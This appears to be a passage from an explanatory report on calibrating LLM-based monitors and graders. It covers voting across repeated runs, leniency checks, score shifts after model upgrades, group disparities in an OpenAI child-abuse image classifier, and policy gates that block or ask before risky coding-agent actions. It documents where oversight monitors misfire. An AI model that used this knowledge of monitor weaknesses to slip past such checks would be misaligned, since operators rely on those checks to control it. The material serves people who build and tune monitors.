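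An operator can set a numerical threshold for a monitor that gives only verdicts by running it several times and choosing how many runs must fail a response before it is flagged. Five runs of a single prompt give five possible settings, from one failure to five. Requiring all five runs to agree reduces false alarms if the monitor's errors vary between runs. For example, a monitor that wrongly fails each good response in a random 10% of runs will fail the same one five times in a row only once in 100,000 responses. But if it wrongly fails the same 10% of responses every time, requiring agreement removes none of those false alarms. For a very consistent monitor, all five settings will give nearly the same result.

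Rohlfs and colleagues also made sure that the more lenient graders still caught serious faults. They wrote 570 responses with unmistakable violations and required each of the most safety-critical graders to catch every violation written for it. After the changes, all 21 did. Because these violations were meant to be obvious, the test can't show whether the graders now miss more of the subtle ones. The grader with the smallest set caught 12 out of 12, which is also compatible with a true hit rate as low as 73.5%.

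When a vendor upgraded the model behind a team's grader for factual accuracy, the share of responses that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day, even though the responses had not become worse. A numerical cut-off would not have protected the team, because a new model can shift the scores as easily as the verdicts.

### One cut-off for different groups

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that helps organisations find images of child sexual abuse. The company compared it with its existing tool on images users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images, find about the same number of abusive ones, and be right about twice as often when it flagged an image.

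Both describe the same result, because if the new classifier makes 52% as many flags and the same number are correct, each flag is 1.9 times as likely to be right. If the estimate is right, the new classifier discriminates better, since raising the threshold alone would also have missed more of the abusive images.

Organisations that tested the classifier reported results from different stages of their processes. At one, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At another, one flagged case in four led to a ban. We can't compare these figures as measures of the classifier, because the first covers only high scores and the second also depends on the company's rules for banning people. They do show why a score is useful, since an organisation can review the highest-scoring cases first and treat the lower ones differently, which a single yes-or-no flag would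 not allow.

OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes how a model works and performs. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) praise it for giving users the information they need to choose cut-offs and decide when a person should review an image. They also warn that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other groups.

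On the z scale, this is a difference of 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations. The classifier may discriminate less well on images of Black children, or it may give all images of them lower scores, whether or not they should be flagged. If it only scores them lower, a lower cut-off for those images would close the gap without raising their false-alarm rate above that of other groups. If it discriminates less well, closing the gap this way would cause more false alarms than in other groups. Hit rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases. A separate cut-off would also require the system to guess the race of the child in each image, so better training data may be more practical in either case.

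### What a number can't express

The case for a numeric threshold is strongest when the operator wants to trade one kind of error for another and the score already ranks cases well. The operator can aim for a 1% false-alarm rate and check whether the monitor meets it. If the system stores its scores, the operator can also work out how a different cut-off would have treated last month's cases without running the monitor again. Testing a new prompt requires a new run, and its effect on one judge is a poor guide to its effect on another because models differ so much in how they respond to strict wording.

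Rewording also has side effects that moving a cut-off does not. When Weng and colleagues reworded safety policies, 18% to 43% of all verdict changes occurred on records with a clear correct label, after rewrites that kept the policy's meaning. Moving a cut-off changes the verdicts on the cases nearest to it first, so it can't reverse a clear verdict while leaving a doubtful one alone. Unplanned shifts sometimes help, as when an earlier audit probably helped Ministral by making it more lenient, but the operator can only tell by measuring both kinds of error.

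Many LLM judges don't provide a score good enough to set a threshold on. One example is the judge of medical answers that passed almost everything in tests by DeLucia and colleagues. If finer ratings don't help, the model's provider hides the probabilities, and repeated runs nearly always agree, changing the wording may be the only way left to adjust the threshold.

A cut-off also treats every kind of fault on its scale alike. An operator might want an agent to push code to one repository freely but ask before changing a production database, and a single cut-off can't express that. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) handles this with 28 written rule templates, each with its own recommended response. The templates block permanent file deletion by default, require asking the user before deploying to production, and allow pushes to a named repository. The model's probabilities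 are separate from these responses, so an operator can change "ask" to "block" without affecting how well the model recognises the action. The study's stated conclusion is that explicit policy boundaries improve detection and reduce false alarms, a combination that moving a cut-off can't produce.

Wording and a number work well together when they do different jobs. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guard system in which every request can carry its own written policy and numerical sensitivity, and contrasts this with Qwen3Guard's two fixed settings, strict and loose. The policy defines what counts as a fault, and the number sets how sure the monitor must be that one is present. An operator who sees too many false alarms can then look at the wrongly flagged cases to decide which control to change. If the monitor is flagging things the operator considers acceptable, the policy needs editing.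 If it is applying the right definition but flagging cases on weak evidence, the operator should raise the threshold.

However, any edit to the policy can shift the scores, even if the order of the cases stays the same. A cut-off chosen under the old text may then give a different false-alarm rate under the new one, as the cut-off for medical notes did when Fox and colleagues moved their judge from test notes to real ones. The operator has to reset the cut-off after each change of prompt, model or kind of work, using recent good cases that the monitor has not seen. A 1% limit on false alarms requires at least 299 such cases each time. An operator who can't collect that many will not know the false-alarm rate with much confidence, whether a sentence or a number sets the threshold.
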